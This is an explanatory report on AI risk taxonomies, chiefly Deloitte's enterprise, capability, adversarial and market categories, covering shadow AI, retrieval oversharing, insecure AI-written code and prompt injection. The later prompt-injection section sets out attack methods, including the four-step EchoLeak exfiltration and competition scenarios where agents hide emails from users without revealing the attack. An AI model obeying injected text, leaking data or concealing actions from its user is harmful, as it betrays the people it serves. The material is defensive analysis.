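# Taxonomies of AI risk: enterprise, capability, adversarial and market categories

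## The four categories and where they come from

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways AI can cause loss into named categories by a stated rule. Consulting firms, standards bodies and researchers publish these taxonomies, and companies use them to decide who should deal with which risk. In 2025, the professional services firm Deloitte divided the risks of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request) into risks to the enterprise, risks to the AI's capabilities, risks from adversaries who use AI, and risks from the marketplace. The vocabulary behind such schemes is older than AI and comes from ordinary risk management.

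### The vocabulary of risk

US federal guidance defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". That is too general to act on, so practitioners break risk into parts. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes each risk in terms of an asset, a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence.

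One of their examples is a retailer's website. The website is the asset, meaning anything that helps an organisation reach its aims, including people, buildings and data. The threat is a power cut, though a threat need not be intentional. The vulnerability is the condition that lets the threat do harm, such as the servers having only one electricity supply. The consequence is that customers cannot place orders, and some may never come back. A control, here a backup generator, makes the loss less likely or smaller.

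Before paying for the generator, the website's owner can ask the local utility how often the power has failed. Suppose it fails once every five years on average and each failure costs $50,000 in sales. The expected loss is then $10,000 a year, so a reliable generator that costs $4,000 a year is worth having. If the generator costs $15,000 a year, it probably isn't worth having, and the owner might buy insurance or accept the risk instead.

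### What companies do with a taxonomy

A company keeps its risks in a risk register, a list that usually gives each one an owner, a likelihood, a cost and a control. Quinn and colleagues describe how managers merge the registers for single computer systems into one for each part of the organisation, and then into one for the whole. This only works if everyone uses the same categories. Otherwise one team's "data leak" and another team's "privacy incident" stay on separate lines, and nobody notices that several moderate exposures add up to more than the board would tolerate.

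Categories also help people find risks they have missed. In OCTAVE Allegro, a method from Carnegie Mellon University that Quinn and colleagues cite, risk managers draw a tree of threats with four branches: people using technical means, people using physical means, technical faults, and events outside the organisation's control, such as natural disasters. If a branch stays empty, either the organisation has no risks of that kind or the risk managers have missed them.

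Risk categories also help divide the work. Staffordshire PFCC's *Risk and Issue Management Framework and Process* (2023), from an English police and fire commissioner's office, takes its categories from the UK Government's *The Orange Book*, the state's general guidance on managing risk. They include strategy, governance and operations. "Governance" covers unclear priorities and accountabilities, which are problems for senior management, whereas a badly designed process is a problem for whoever runs it. *The Orange Book* also groups existing requirements for controls, so that public bodies can check whether staff meet them. Spending is divided in the same way, since leaders who set priorities among risks also decide what to spend on them. For most of these purposes, giving each category to someone who can act on it matters more than making the taxonomy philosophically tidy.

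### The parts of a generative AI system

Many AI risks are specific to one part of a system. Developers begin with training data, large collections of text, images and audio that they gather from the web, generate with other models or select by hand. They use this data to build a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The model produces output by predicting what is likely to follow its input. A model that works mainly with text is called a large language model (LLM).

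The input, called the prompt, contains the user's request and usually some standing instructions from the company that runs the service. In many business systems, a search program also finds relevant passages in the company's files and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In Deloitte's example, medical staff at a health care company ask about a patient's history in ordinary language, and the system fetches the records.

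An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools, which are other programs that its model can operate, such as a calendar, a database or a payment system. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the usual business agent as an LLM that directs the tools within set limits. The centre looks for risk along the whole chain, from the training data to what people decide to do with the output.

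A company that buys its AI from a supplier controls only part of the system. It can write the instructions, choose the documents and limit the tools, but it did not pick the training data and often cannot find out where the data came from.

### Deloitte's scheme

Deloitte published *Managing gen AI risks* in 2025 as the last of three articles on engineering with generative AI, after one on software quality and one on obstacles to good data and models. It is meant to help the people who run security and risk in large companies, especially chief information security officers, decide where to spend their security budgets. Its four categories contain fourteen headings, which the table condenses slightly.

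| Category | Definition | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk | Threats to an organisation's operations and data | Loss of privacy, data security or intellectual property; flaws in AI-written code and staff use of unapproved AI tools |
| Capability risk | Malfunction of the AI system, or misuse of its vulnerabilities | Prompt injection (text written so that the model treats it as instructions); evasion (an altered input that makes a finished model go wrong); data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from or looks things up in); hallucination (plausible but false output that no attacker caused) |
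| Adversarial risk | Threats from malicious people who use generative AI | AI-generated malware; more convincing phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up money or access; impersonation with fake voices and video |
| Market risk | Economic, legal and competitive pressures on how organisations deploy and secure AI | Changing regulation; strain on computing power and electricity; new supply chains for data centres; dependence on one vendor; returns below expectations |

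An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot could face all four categories of risk within a month. An employee pastes a customer's medical file into a personal account with an outside AI service (enterprise). The chatbot invents a policy clause, and a claims handler relies on it (capability). A fraudster uses a cloned voice to make a claim by phone (adversarial). The chatbot's supplier doubles its price, and switching suppliers would take a year (market).

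Three of the names can mislead a reader who knows them from elsewhere. AI researchers generally use "capability" for what a system is able to do, so "capability risk" might suggest an AI that is too powerful. Deloitte means the risk that a system breaks down or that somebody subverts it. In machine-learning research, "adversarial" usually describes an attack on a model, but Deloitte puts those attacks under capability and uses "adversarial" for people who use AI to attack others. In finance, "market risk" means the risk of losses from price movements, while Deloitte's market category includes new reporting rules and electricity shortages.

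Deloitte has not used one set of names consistently. *The power of Gen AI is real. So are the vulnerabilities*, a later post from Deloitte's Danish firm, keeps the four categories but calls the second "model risks". That name is easier to understand but narrower if taken literally, because an attacker can also work through retrieved documents or tools, which lie outside the model. Deloitte's technology trends report for 2026 divides the risks by technical layer instead.

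The wording of the four categories shows that they are sorted by two different rules. Risks *to* the enterprise and *to* capabilities are named for the asset, while risks *from* adversaries and *from* the marketplace are named for the threat. A single event can therefore fall under one category of each kind.

### Ten interviews and a survey

The scheme rests on three kinds of material. Deloitte interviewed ten of its own leaders in generative AI, risk and security between July and November 2024, reviewed the existing literature, and reanalysed a survey of cybersecurity decision-makers from June 2024. It describes the work on the interviews as thematic analysis, a method in which researchers go through what people said, mark the subjects that recur and group them under headings. (For the three articles together, Deloitte counts more than 40 interviews with specialists.)

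The survey is the largest of these sources. According to Deloitte's *The Promise of Cyber*, the main report on it, 1,196 people in 43 countries took part. All were at director level or higher in organisations with at least 1,000 employees and $500 million in annual revenue, so the survey excludes a firm of fifty people that buys the same chatbot.

Deloitte drew eight risks specific to generative AI from the answers, including hallucination and similar threats to information integrity, social engineering (tricking people into harmful actions) and poor governance. Respondents worried about all eight about equally, and 77% were concerned "to a large extent" about how the risks might affect their cybersecurity strategies.

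That 77% is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's other figures. Among the 203 respondents in the United States, Deloitte (2024) reports that on average only 31% were "largely concerned" about AI-related risks, with 33% to 35% for each of the four risks it names. Americans might worry less, though they were no more timid than others elsewhere in the survey, where 43% of them used AI in their cybersecurity programmes to a large extent, against 39% worldwide. More likely, the 77% combines people who answered "to a moderate extent" with those who answered "to a large extent", as Deloitte does openly with other questions in the main report. This is a guess, since Deloitte does not confirm it, but if it is right, the 77% reflects much milder concern.

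The evenness of the answers is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to set priorities. Even among the 163 respondents whose organisations Deloitte rates as most mature in cybersecurity, the four leading risks are almost level:

- difficulty in explaining the AI's outputs, 82%
- threats to the integrity of information, 81%
- developing controls for people and AI working together, 81%
- data poisoning, 80%

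These risks may matter equally, or people with little experience of any of them might give similar answers about each one. Either way, the averages don't show which risk should get money first, or why the boundary between two categories should be in one place rather than another.

The eight risks also do not fit neatly into the four categories. Explainability, the top concern in the mature group and among the Americans, has no heading of its own. Market risk has five headings, more than any other category, yet none of the survey risks that Deloitte names is about vendors, electricity or returns on investment. Deloitte draws on its other surveys for those topics, such as one in which organisations ranked compliance with regulation as their biggest concern about generative AI. The four categories therefore seem to come more from the judgement of the interviewees and researchers than from the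 survey.

That judgement is useful because people who advise large companies on security hear about many problems, and ten of them can probably produce a decent first checklist. But they cannot supply evidence on how often each kind of loss happens or what it costs. Deloitte does not report trying to sort recorded incidents into the categories, or checking whether two people working separately would sort the same incidents alike. The interviews ended in November 2024, and agents are not among the fourteen headings.

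Deloitte also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells advice on generative AI risk and governance, an area in which it sees "a need for action", and its clients include nearly 90% of the world's 500 largest companies. An adviser has more to gain from a long list of risks than from a short one. That is a reason to check the list against independent evidence, but hardly to reject it, and the firm has sometimes argued against its own interest. Its 2026 report, *5 Paradoxes Shaping the Future of Cyber*, covers a follow-up survey of 1,058 business and technology leaders. They ranked "adversarial AI", which in this report includes attacks on AI systems as well as attacks with them, second among the factors that limit their ability to deal with security problems. Deloitte commented that, based on its work with clients, such worries "may be inflated relative to the actual risks posed today".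 It suggested that companies might achieve more by dealing with accidental data exposure and misuse of sensitive data, which are mostly enterprise risks in the 2025 scheme.

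## Risks to the enterprise: data, intellectual property, code and staff use

Staff leaked company data long before they had chatbots, often without meaning any harm. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, convenience was a motive in 60% of the breaches where insiders misused their access. A common case is an employee who emails work files to a personal account to keep working at home.

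Generative AI adds new ways to do this. Staff paste material into outside tools, and a company's own AI system can show documents to the wrong colleagues. (An attacker can also extract data through prompt injection.)

### Staff and unapproved tools

Suppose an engineer copies the company's source code into a chatbot on a personal account to get help with a fault. The supplier now has a copy of the code. The company has no contract covering that account, so it cannot insist that the supplier delete the code or keep it out of future training data. It probably doesn't know that the code has been shared. Deloitte recounts that Samsung banned its employees from using generative AI tools in 2023 after learning that some of them had accidentally leaked sensitive data in this way.

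Security staff call the use of AI without the employer's approval "shadow AI". Deloitte's 2026 technology trends report uses the term for whole systems that teams set up on their own, some of which can make decisions and act on other systems.

The most direct measurements come from software on company devices. Hylender and colleagues report that 45% of employees used an AI service at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. Of these users, 67% used non-company accounts, down from 72%. But if both figures describe the same group of users, the share of all employees who use AI through such accounts rose from about 11% to about 30%.

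Using a personal account does not prove that anyone uploaded a secret, but the report also draws on software that detects sensitive data leaving a company. Among the uploads to AI tools that this software flagged, source code was by far the most common type of data, and 3.2% involved research and technical documents.

Surveys give a wider range of answers, and companies with something to sell paid for several of them:

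- Lenovo, which sells computers and AI services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. Up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.
- The security news site Cybernews surveyed more than 1,000 employees in the United States. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* gives its result as 59%, and 93% among executives and senior managers.
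- Researchers at MIT interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They found that staff at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, as Fortune (2025) reported. The 90% counts companies, so a firm with a handful of users presumably counts as much as one where everybody does it.

Reported AI use also seems to be higher in questionnaires than in device records. More than 70% of Lenovo's respondents said they used AI every week, as did 86% of 2,000 British and American employees surveyed by BlackFog, a security vendor, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Verizon found only 45%, even with a looser test of once in 15 days. Its data are somewhat older and cover only company devices, and people who answer surveys about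 AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

The main source on costs is an annual study of data breaches that IBM (2026) sponsors and the Ponemon Institute carries out. The latest round covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that security incidents involving shadow AI affected 43% of the sample, up from 20%, although Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of incidents. About half of these incidents led to lost or compromised data. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

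That $400,000 gap is weak evidence that shadow AI makes a breach more expensive. Firms with loose controls might pay more for any breach, and Ponemon extrapolates the costs instead of taking them from company accounts. The sample leaves out companies that had no breach. IBM also sells the kind of security products that the findings favour.

The usual control is an approved tool, with a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data, plus some monitoring of other tools. It fails when the approved tool is worse than what staff can get for themselves, which the Journal of Accountancy describes as common. It also fails when nobody checks for unapproved use. Network logs or expense claims for AI subscriptions might help identify an analyst who pastes customer records into a chatbot, which a written policy cannot do. Only 29% of the breached organisations regularly audited for unapproved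 AI, and only 32% had a finished policy on AI governance. An outright ban like Samsung's may push some of the use onto personal phones, where the company cannot monitor it.

Companies can use many of their existing methods for finding unapproved software to find unapproved AI tools. Rich Baich, the head of information security at AT&T, told Deloitte that "the only difference with AI is speed and impact". AI also seems to differ a little in how leaks happen. Emailing a file home was separate from the task itself, but an employee who wants a chatbot's help with a document has to share the document with it, so the leak happens as part of the work.

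### Retrieval systems and wide permissions

Data can also leak inside a company, through a system that management has approved. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches a company's emails and files before it answers. Microsoft says the assistant draws only on material the user already has permission to view, but those permissions are often wrong.

Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site with sensitive personnel documents that someone has shared with "Everyone except external users". Before Copilot, an employee had to know about the site and find the right page, which limited the damage from such mistakes. Now an employee can ask Copilot about pay, for example, and the contents appear in the answer. Microsoft considers such oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

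The control is least privilege, which means that people can open only what their jobs require. Microsoft lists several ways permissions become too wide, including default settings that share files with everyone and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the surrounding site. A company can scan for these errors and correct them, but the work is tedious because staff keep creating files, joining groups and sending links. *SoK*, a 2026 review of privacy in retrieval systems, adds that people put personal details in documents without realising that a search program will later index them.

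A company that builds its own retrieval system must also decide when the software checks permissions. Many systems fetch the most relevant passages first and then discard the forbidden ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting these systems, cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which this order still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries. That figure covers text the search fetched, which the user did not necessarily read. If the database enforces the permissions, the search never returns the forbidden passages. In a test by Budigi and Sirigiri, this method cut leakage between separate customers' data from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The two starting rates are too far apart for a company to predict its own from either, but both results favour checking permissions early.

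Even then, data can leak if the database's labels are wrong or the software has to infer permissions from ordinary language. It can also leak in a shared chat. If an assistant searches with a manager's permissions, a contractor in the same chat sees the answer too. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the system must check the permissions of everyone taking part. The paper also warns that a model trained further on a company's own documents may reveal their contents to people who could not open the originals.

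Some companies add a second barrier by labelling documents as confidential and setting Copilot to ignore anything with that label. This barrier failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat used labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February.

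DIGIT reported Microsoft's defence that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the emails were the users' own, and the immediate harm was probably small. But a company that relied on the labels to keep some material away from AI lacked the protection it thought it had. The writer at Office365ITPros, whose own organisation had the fault, learned of it from a reader's comment.

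### Intellectual property

A company can lose its trade secrets through the leaks above. It can also use somebody else's work without permission, or find that it does not own what an AI produced for it.

The second group of problems starts with training data. Deloitte notes that suppliers of data and models often don't verify who made a work or who holds the copyright. A model may later reproduce part of a protected work, and a marketing team may publish the output without recognising the work in it. Companies also infringed copyright before AI, for example by copying pictures from the web, but the person who copied a picture knew there was an original.

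US courts had answered parts of the legal question by the end of 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement left open claims about what the models produce, which matter most to a company that only uses a model.

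A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright. The applicant had named a machine as the sole author, so the court did not have to decide how much human editing would be enough. A company that publishes an unedited AI illustration may therefore have no copyright to stop a competitor from using it.

The main control is data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and what its owner allows. Deloitte points to the Data & Trust Alliance's common standard for such records, a joint effort by 19 corporations. Lineage records help with data that a company collects itself, but do little when it buys a model from a supplier who will not disclose the sources. The company then has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Some suppliers promise to cover a customer's costs if someone sues over the model's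 output, usually on conditions that the customer has to read carefully.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Insecure code is the enterprise risk with the best experimental evidence. A developer tells a coding agent what a feature should do, the agent writes it, and the developer checks that it works. The developer can easily miss a security flaw during that check, because the feature behaves properly for honest users.

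Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often AI agents write insecure code. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and created 450 tasks by removing the code around each one, in amounts ranging from a single function to a large part of the program. Six leading agents had to rewrite the missing code from instructions that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

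Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. In one case, an agent rebuilt a program for importing files, fixed a fault it had found with its own tests, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because an uploaded file could determine which kinds of software object the program created, a well-known vulnerability.

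Every task in the benchmark comes from part of an earlier program that had a serious flaw, and the researchers favoured hard cases, so the results do not show that three quarters of AI-written code is insecure. Nor do they show that people do better, since human developers presumably wrote most of those earlier programs. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tests and was one of the six tested, though it ranked in the middle.

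The agents' success at writing working, secure code varied widely with the type of flaw. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure when the risk was a memory error, which a programmer can prevent with a check at that point in the code. The figure was 0.7% when the risk was revealing private information. The instructions did not specify which information was private, and the agents rarely worked it out. Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. The success rate rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of them, but results on privacy flaws hardly improved.

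In 2024, Deloitte's interviewees worried that AI might amplify weaknesses already in a company's code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this concern in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They prepared two versions of each of 20 tasks in real software projects. Both versions were missing the same function, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. Five agents attempted every version five times.

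With insecure code nearby, the share of secure results fell by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The sample was small, at twenty tasks, and the researchers chose places where there was similar code to copy. In a separate experiment, agents wrote new web applications beside unrelated insecure ones, and the share fell by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring applications. A company with old, flawed software should still expect its agents to reproduce some of the flaws. Telling the agents not to copy bugs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

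Code review is the main control, and it was imperfect before AI. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an older test on code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which an automatic scanner found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human inspectors found it in 73.84%. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is secure. Human inspection is slow, however, and agents produce more code than people can read. AI may also make reviewers less careful. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

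Agents can do part of the reviewing. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check their own flawed code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A different model may catch more, since Wu and colleagues found that for 44% of the tasks, at least one of their six agents produced a secure solution, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. Human reviewers could then concentrate on who may see which data, because the agents did worst there and a reminder barely helped.

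## Prompt injection

Most leaks through AI tools are accidents, but an attacker can also cause one on purpose through prompt injection, which Deloitte classes as a capability risk. The attacker only has to get instructions into text that a company's AI will read, and an email is often enough. The attack doesn't require breaking into a computer or planting a hidden trigger in the model's training data.

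### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar problem. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a shop's website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the search box, a visitor who types SQL instead of a product name can make the database reveal or change its records. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as something to look up, even if it contains SQL.

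In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a prompt does not separate instructions from data. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all of them. In the article's example, a recruitment system tells a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter can't see the line, but it enters the prompt with the rest of the CV.

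Developers mark which part of a prompt came from whom and train models to give the developer's instructions priority. This makes a model likely to keep the parts separate but doesn't guarantee it. A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A coding agent has to follow the installation steps in a project's manual, and an assistant that a manager asks to handle the requests in an email has to act on them. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on what the user wanted, and the model has to work that out from a prompt that an attacker may have partly written.

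### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection*, the first of a long series of blog posts. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown the attack working on GPT-3, an early language model.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might get a retailer's chatbot to offer a discount that the retailer's instructions forbid. In indirect injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker leaves text in a web page, email or document for somebody else's AI to read. The attacker never uses the system, so the user is usually a victim.

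OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, uses "jailbreak" for a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. Jailbreaks and injections can use much the same tricks of wording, but a jailbreak mainly endangers whoever the user goes on to harm, while an injection harms the company that runs the system or the people who rely on it. Indirect injection is generally the bigger worry for a company because anyone who can send it an email can try.

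### From an email to a leak

One well-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at the security firm Aim Security made public in June 2025. (Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.) The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions that seem to address the employee and never mention an AI, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.
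2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot's search adds the attacker's email to the prompt along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It takes sensitive details from the documents and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. This sends the address, with the details in it, to the attacker.

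The employee didn't have to click on anything. Correct file permissions would not have stopped the attack either, because Copilot used only documents the employee was allowed to see. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and reported no affected customers, so the case shows only how a loss could occur. The repair blocked this attack, but it could not make the model reliably separate instructions from data.

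### Tools and private data

The damage an injection can do depends on what the system can access. If the recruitment model can only score CVs, an injection can at worst get the wrong candidate an interview. An injected instruction in a CV could make the model email personnel files to a stranger if it can also open those files and send emails. David C advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

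Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that Willison wrote about in November 2025, makes this easier to apply. An agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of the following: exposure to text from strangers, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or send information out. Copilot had all three in EchoLeak, although few people would have realized that loading an image could send information out.

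Links to other services make all three more likely. Researchers at the security firm Radware found a group of flaws, which they called ZombieAgent, in the feature that connects ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and the software site GitHub. According to BeyondMachines, an attacker could use indirect injection to turn the assistant into a lasting spying tool. BeyondMachines recommends turning off the assistant's memory unless a team needs it, since an instruction stored there can affect later conversations.

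The harm can also spread to a company's customers. Willison's *security* pages include a case from early 2026 involving Cline, a coding tool whose developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and prompting the agent was enough to compromise the versions of Cline released to users.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software flaws, puts prompt injection first in its list for applications built on language models. Its list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with "agent goal hijack", a wider category that covers prompt injection and other ways of redirecting an agent.

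### How often attacks succeed

Many of the published success rates for prompt injection come from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls the text of a marketing email, tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it.

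About 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker gets one message and cannot adapt it to the agent's reply.

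Gray Swan then built a fixed test from about 1,800 of the most effective attacks in its competitions. The September 2026 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra report the chance that at least one attack works within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
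| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact gaps between the models, because the two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and the models had different safeguards. Success rates also depend on the type of work. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when it controlled a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and none when it used other tools.

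### Why the number of attempts matters

The risk from an attack with a 1% success rate depends on how many times the attacker can try. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts can take very little effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

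In practice, repeated attempts aren't independent, which usually helps the defender. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed within ten tries 38% of the time and within 100 tries more than 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

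A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed on half of a company's AI tasks and none succeed on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task is about 43%, compared with 63% if every task had a 1% rate. Such a company would gain more from finding the weak tasks than from lowering the average a little.

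A coding test of Fable 5.1 fits this pattern. With a filter on, about 2% of an automated attacker's attempts succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. If those attempts had been independent, it would have broken about 39 scenarios, but it broke 18.

### Stronger attackers

A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to resist over time, because developers learn to defend against it. Gray Swan therefore built a stronger automated attacker for the coding scenarios and trained it on the same 40 scenarios it would later attack. Without filters against injection, 56.87% of its attempts on the Fable 5.1 service succeeded, and it broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive, since few real attackers can practise on a copy of their target. But the result shows that the 0.3% from the fixed coding test is little help in predicting how often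 an attacker with more time would succeed.

In the same test, a separate filter meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The safeguard against hacking had therefore increased the risk from prompt injection. Fable 5.1 may not be quite as resistant as this result suggests, because the filter could have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older model.

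OpenAI found a similar gap between attackers when it ran its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a replica of the competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. A company that relies on human testers may therefore underestimate its exposure to attackers who can build or buy such a tool.

### Defences

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to invent injections and trains its models to ignore them while still completing the user's task. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, this raised the share of attacks that failed from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so about one attack in 480 succeeded instead of one in 27. Nobody can test every possible wording, so training makes a successful injection less likely but can't rule it out.

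The company that builds the application can also mark outside text as data when it writes the prompt. David C reports that this makes attacks harder, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists one such technique, spotlighting, among Microsoft's defences. The marks are just more text in the prompt, and the model can misjudge them.

Some filters outside the main model check incoming text for instructions, and others check the agent's actions before they take effect. Their value varies a lot. Against the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's incoming filter cut the success rate on Claude Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but on Claude Sonnet 5 only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Simple lists of forbidden phrases are weaker because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. In a test of agents that use a web browser, both kinds of filter together stopped every attack on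 Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. However, those attacks came from earlier work against an older model, and nobody had rewritten them to get past the filters. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

Separating privileges offers a firmer guarantee. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After an assistant reads a stranger's email, it can't open the payroll file, however persuasive the email is, because ordinary software blocks the request. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more flexible design, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Microsoft's FIDES tracks where information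 came from and uses fixed rules to control where it may go.

These designs can guarantee that an agent doesn't take certain actions, as long as the rules are right and the software enforces them, but not that its answers are true. A false bank account number in a supplier's invoice, for example, can pass through as ordinary data. The designs also make agents less useful. A customer service agent that loses access to order records whenever it reads a customer's email can't do much of its job.

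Human approval is the usual compromise for actions such as payments. It works only if software outside the model enforces the pause, since injected text might otherwise cause the model to skip it. The person also needs to see the actual payment or message, not just the agent's description, which an attacker may have shaped. Agents keep records of their steps, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Someone who approves fifty routine requests a day may also stop reading them carefully.

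Monitoring can at least make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. David C suggests logging the model's inputs and outputs and looking for failed tool calls, which may mean somebody is still refining an attack.

### Whether anyone can fix it

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The article compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its powers for someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking. David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", because training, marking and filtering all try to add a distinction the technology does not make. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

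The best reply is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a test of screen control, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By September, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's test of the same kind of work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases that claim on a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5.

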